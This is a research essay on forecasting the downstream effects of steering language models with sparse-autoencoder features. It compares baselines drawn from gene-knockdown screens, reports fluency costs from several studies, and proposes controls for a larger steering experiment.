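The mean baseline does well for genes because many knockdowns disturb the same processes, such as growth. In a language model, the most likely shared effect is a loss of fluency. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested many behaviours and reports coherence scores that averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour instead. Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of their outputs at one layer because the text was very short, repetitive or extremely improbable. That filter makes sense for measuring refusals, but it would remove much of any shared effect.

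But the loss of fluency depends heavily on the direction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measured a model's perplexity on Wikipedia text while steering it. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss, so a perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

| Steering strength | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
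|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six random vectors | 5.67–5.85 | 5.12–5.21 | 4.86–4.90 | 4.89–4.94 | 5.19–5.32 | 5.81–6.09 |
| Four deception directions | 64–1,313 | 14–65 | 7.0–8.0 | 5.5–6.2 | 9.4–57 | 36–11,146 |

Stronger steering raised perplexity in every case, but at a strength of 1.5, perplexity varied by a factor of more than 300 across the four deception directions. An average over directions would correctly predict that fluency falls but would give little indication of how much. Random vectors harmed fluency much less. Chalnev and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-2-2B, where random vectors left coherence unchanged at first and then reduced it gradually. Predicting no change may therefore be a strong baseline for weak steering in arbitrary directions.

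A short calculation suggests what a shared response to steering should look like. Let $y$ be some downstream quantity, $g$ its gradient and $K$ its matrix of second derivatives. Averaging the effect of $\alpha d_f$ over many features gives

$$\overline{\Delta y} \approx \alpha\, g\cdot\bar d + \tfrac12\alpha^2\,\overline{d_f^\top K d_f}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average decoder direction. If the directions mostly cancel, the first term is small. For 500 perpendicular directions of length 1, for example, $\bar d$ has a length of only 0.045. The second term need not cancel, because it is the same for $d_f$ and $-d_f$. A shared response should therefore grow roughly with the square of the strength and appear whichever way one steers.

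The random vectors fit this pattern fairly well. At the midpoint of each range, log perplexity rose about 1.9 times as much between strengths 1 and 1.5 as between 0.5 and 1. Squared growth would give a ratio of 1.67, and linear growth a ratio of 1. In most gene screens, the first-order effects are less likely to cancel because every target is pushed the same way, usually down.

A few examples also suggest that steering with different features can change the same downstream features. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with a feature representing months, the largest change was in a feature with no clear meaning that is active on 45% of tokens. That feature also changed most when they steered with a feature for the word "say". Another common feature, active on 48% of tokens, had the second-largest change when they steered with the "say" feature and the third-largest when they steered with a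 wedding feature. Both common features also have large positive entries in the constant $b$ of their fitted map. But these are selected examples, and features with large activations tend to show large changes in raw units, as highly expressed genes do.

A shared response measured in one setting may not apply in another. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that steering early layers of Llama-3.1-8B tended to produce chaotic text and steering late layers had little effect, although they judged this from examples. The effect also depended on steering strength. Amplifying a tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at strength 2.

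None of this evidence measures the mean effect. Nobody appears to have reported how much steering changes each downstream feature on average across several hundred SAE features. The constant $b$ comes closest, but it depends on the fit and on steering strengths chosen to raise the model's loss by a fixed amount. Ong and colleagues used an average effect as a baseline, but for behaviours of the generated text, not for downstream features.

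The measurement would take little work. Duan has already computed the changes in a panel of downstream features for 14,400 combinations of feature and passage per model, then reduced them to summary scores. The code is public, so someone could rerun it and average the changes before computing the scores.

### A test for steering forecasts

The gene work suggests a larger version of Duan's experiment. Researchers would choose about 500 features at random from one SAE and steer each on 200 passages, recording the change in about 1,000 features at a later layer. That takes 100,000 steered runs, each a single pass through the model. Fixed passages are a good place to start because they give exact differences. A second round could use generated text to measure how much feedback reduces the forecasts' accuracy.

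**Researchers should match steering strengths.** The simplest way is to give every push the same length, set as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. Matching matters when comparing layers as well as features. Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse of Gemma-2-2B's text at layer 24 to activations about 2.5 times as large as at layer 22, which made the same nominal strengths produce larger pushes. The main alternative is to choose strengths that raise the loss equally for every vector, as Chalnev and colleagues did. But that fixes part of the shared response in advance, and it requires steering each new feature before forecasting its effects. Researchers should also test several strengths in both directions, because gradients fail as steering gets stronger and the shared response should grow.

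Researchers should record every panel feature on every passage, as well as the logits. Dividing each feature's change by its usual variation would stop the most active features from dominating the score. In the round with generated text, researchers should keep incoherent outputs and measure their fluency. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measure fluency partly by checking how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model.

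The unsteered run also needs care, because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. Suppose researchers steer by editing the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$, then compare the result with a normal run on $h$. The total edit is

$$(\hat h + \alpha d_f) - h = \alpha d_f + (\hat h - h)$$

The reconstruction error $\hat h - h$ would then appear in the response to every feature, creating a shared response unrelated to steering. The gene data have a similar problem when the same noisy control average is subtracted from every measurement. Guo and colleagues avoid the reconstruction problem by adding the edit to the original activation, and Hoang and colleagues avoid it by using the reconstruction in both runs.

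Tests of steering forecasts should hold out whole groups of features with similar decoder directions. Holding out one feature at a time is too lenient because SAEs often contain near-duplicates. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee-related features in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the features' activations on coffee-related terms overlapped heavily. If four were in the training data, a predictor could forecast the fifth by copying from them. Testing on new passages would also show whether a forecast depends on the texts used to build it.

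**Tests of steering forecasts should compare predictors that use different information.** In the table, $d_f$ has length 1, $e_j$ is the encoder vector of downstream feature $j$, and $z_f$ and $z_j$ are the values of features $f$ and $j$ on unsteered text. In the last row, $m_j$ is a vector of fitted weights.

| Predictor | Forecast change in feature $j$ | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $0$ | None |
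| Mean | $\bar\Delta_j$ | Effects of the training features |
| Decoder overlap | $\alpha\, e_j\cdot d_f$ | SAE weights |
| Covariance column | $\alpha\,\mathrm{cov}(z_j, z_f)/\mathrm{Var}(z_f)$ | Unsteered activations |
| Gradient | $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\phi_j(h)]\cdot d_f$ | Unsteered activations and model weights |
| Fitted linear model | $\bar\Delta_j + m_j\cdot(d_f - \bar d)$ | Effects of the training features and their decoder directions |

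The covariance forecast has a definite size and sign, unlike CIPHER's predictions. The linear model needs strong regularisation because, with about 400 training features and 2,304 numbers in each decoder direction, it could otherwise fit the training data perfectly. One solution is to compress each direction to about ten numbers, as in the gene model.

Gradients lose some of their computational advantage when the target is the whole vector. One backward pass gives the effect of every possible steering direction on one downstream feature, so a panel of 1,000 downstream features takes 1,000 passes per passage, while steering the 500 test features takes only 500. To cover a dictionary of 16,384 features, gradients would still need only 1,000 passes, but steering would need 16,384.

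Researchers should score steering forecasts both as they are and after subtracting the mean training response from the forecast and the result, as *Systema* did for genes. The second score would show whether a predictor captures anything specific to the feature being steered. Steering may also require a third score, with the dominant pattern in the responses removed. In the data of Ong and colleagues, for example, that pattern runs from terse to elaborate answers, and different directions move the model opposite ways along it. Subtracting the mean leaves such a pattern in place, so a predictor could score well by guessing only which way each feature moves the model. The third score would reveal this.

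Researchers should also compare each forecast's score with the best achievable score, which they can estimate by using the average response on half of the passages to predict the average on the other half. They should score forecasts on single passages as well, because most features' effects vary with context, and even a perfect forecast of the average could poorly predict the effect on a single prompt.

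Shuffling each feature's activations among the passages keeps how often it is active but breaks its association with other features. This is a useful control for a summary such as Duan's co-activation entropy, which may partly reflect how common the co-active features are. It is a weak control for the covariance column. The steered feature isn't in the downstream panel, so after shuffling nearly all the covariances are close to zero and the forecast is almost the same as predicting no change. A harder test uses the real covariances of a different feature that is active about as often as the steered one.

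**Test pairs.** For features $f$ and $g$, the interaction is the part of the joint effect that the single effects leave unexplained:

$$I(f,g) = \Delta(f,g) - \Delta(f) - \Delta(g)$$

For fixed steering edits, a first-order gradient forecast always predicts an interaction of zero. The leading term it omits is $\alpha^2 d_f^\top K d_g$, which depends on how the model's sensitivity to one push changes under the other. Testing about 200 feature pairs, half of them often active together and half rarely, would show whether co-activation predicts interactions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found damage that appeared only when they suppressed three features together, which may be such an interaction. Their control, random directions of matched size, would also be useful in this test because two pushes together move the activations further than one.

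### How existing studies compare

The table shows how five steering studies compare with this list. It covers only the forecasts that each study tested, so it excludes decoder directions used as rival steering methods.

| Control | Duan | Khan and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Chalnev and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts a whole vector | No, only summaries | No, only the strength needed | No, one output | Yes, 16,384 features | Yes, 67 behaviours |
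| New cases in testing | Features and passages | Features, in the regression | Prompts | Accuracy not reported | Directions and behaviours |
| No-change baseline | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mean-effect baseline | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Decoder overlap | Yes, as crowding | Yes, as crowding | No | No | Cosine between steering directions |
| Co-activation or covariance | Summary statistics | Average correlation | Probe coefficients | No | Regression between layers |
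| Gradient | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Earlier interventions | Yes | Yes, in the regression | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shuffled activations | No | No | No | No | No |
| Pairs against the sum of single effects | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of the gaps are less serious than they look. The no-change and mean baselines would be meaningless for Duan's summaries and for the strengths that Khan and colleagues predict, because a constant forecast cannot rank features. Both studies have other controls: Duan uses firing frequency and activation magnitude, and Khan and colleagues shuffle the predictor scores among features to see what correlations arise by chance. The shuffle can show that a predictor is related to the outcome, but not that co-activation is the reason.

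The missing mean baseline matters more for Chalnev and colleagues, because their map does forecast a whole vector. The most useful addition for Guo and colleagues would be the no-change baseline.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to forecast the full vector of downstream feature changes from co-activation and compare the forecast with the mean effect of steering. The closest work is the propagation method of Ong and colleagues, whose regression on unsteered text ranked changes in behaviour better than the average effect did. That is encouraging for observational forecasts, but it doesn't show that co-activation between individual features would predict as well. The regression uses the whole activation, so it can separate directions that usually vary together, which a single column of feature covariances cannot do.
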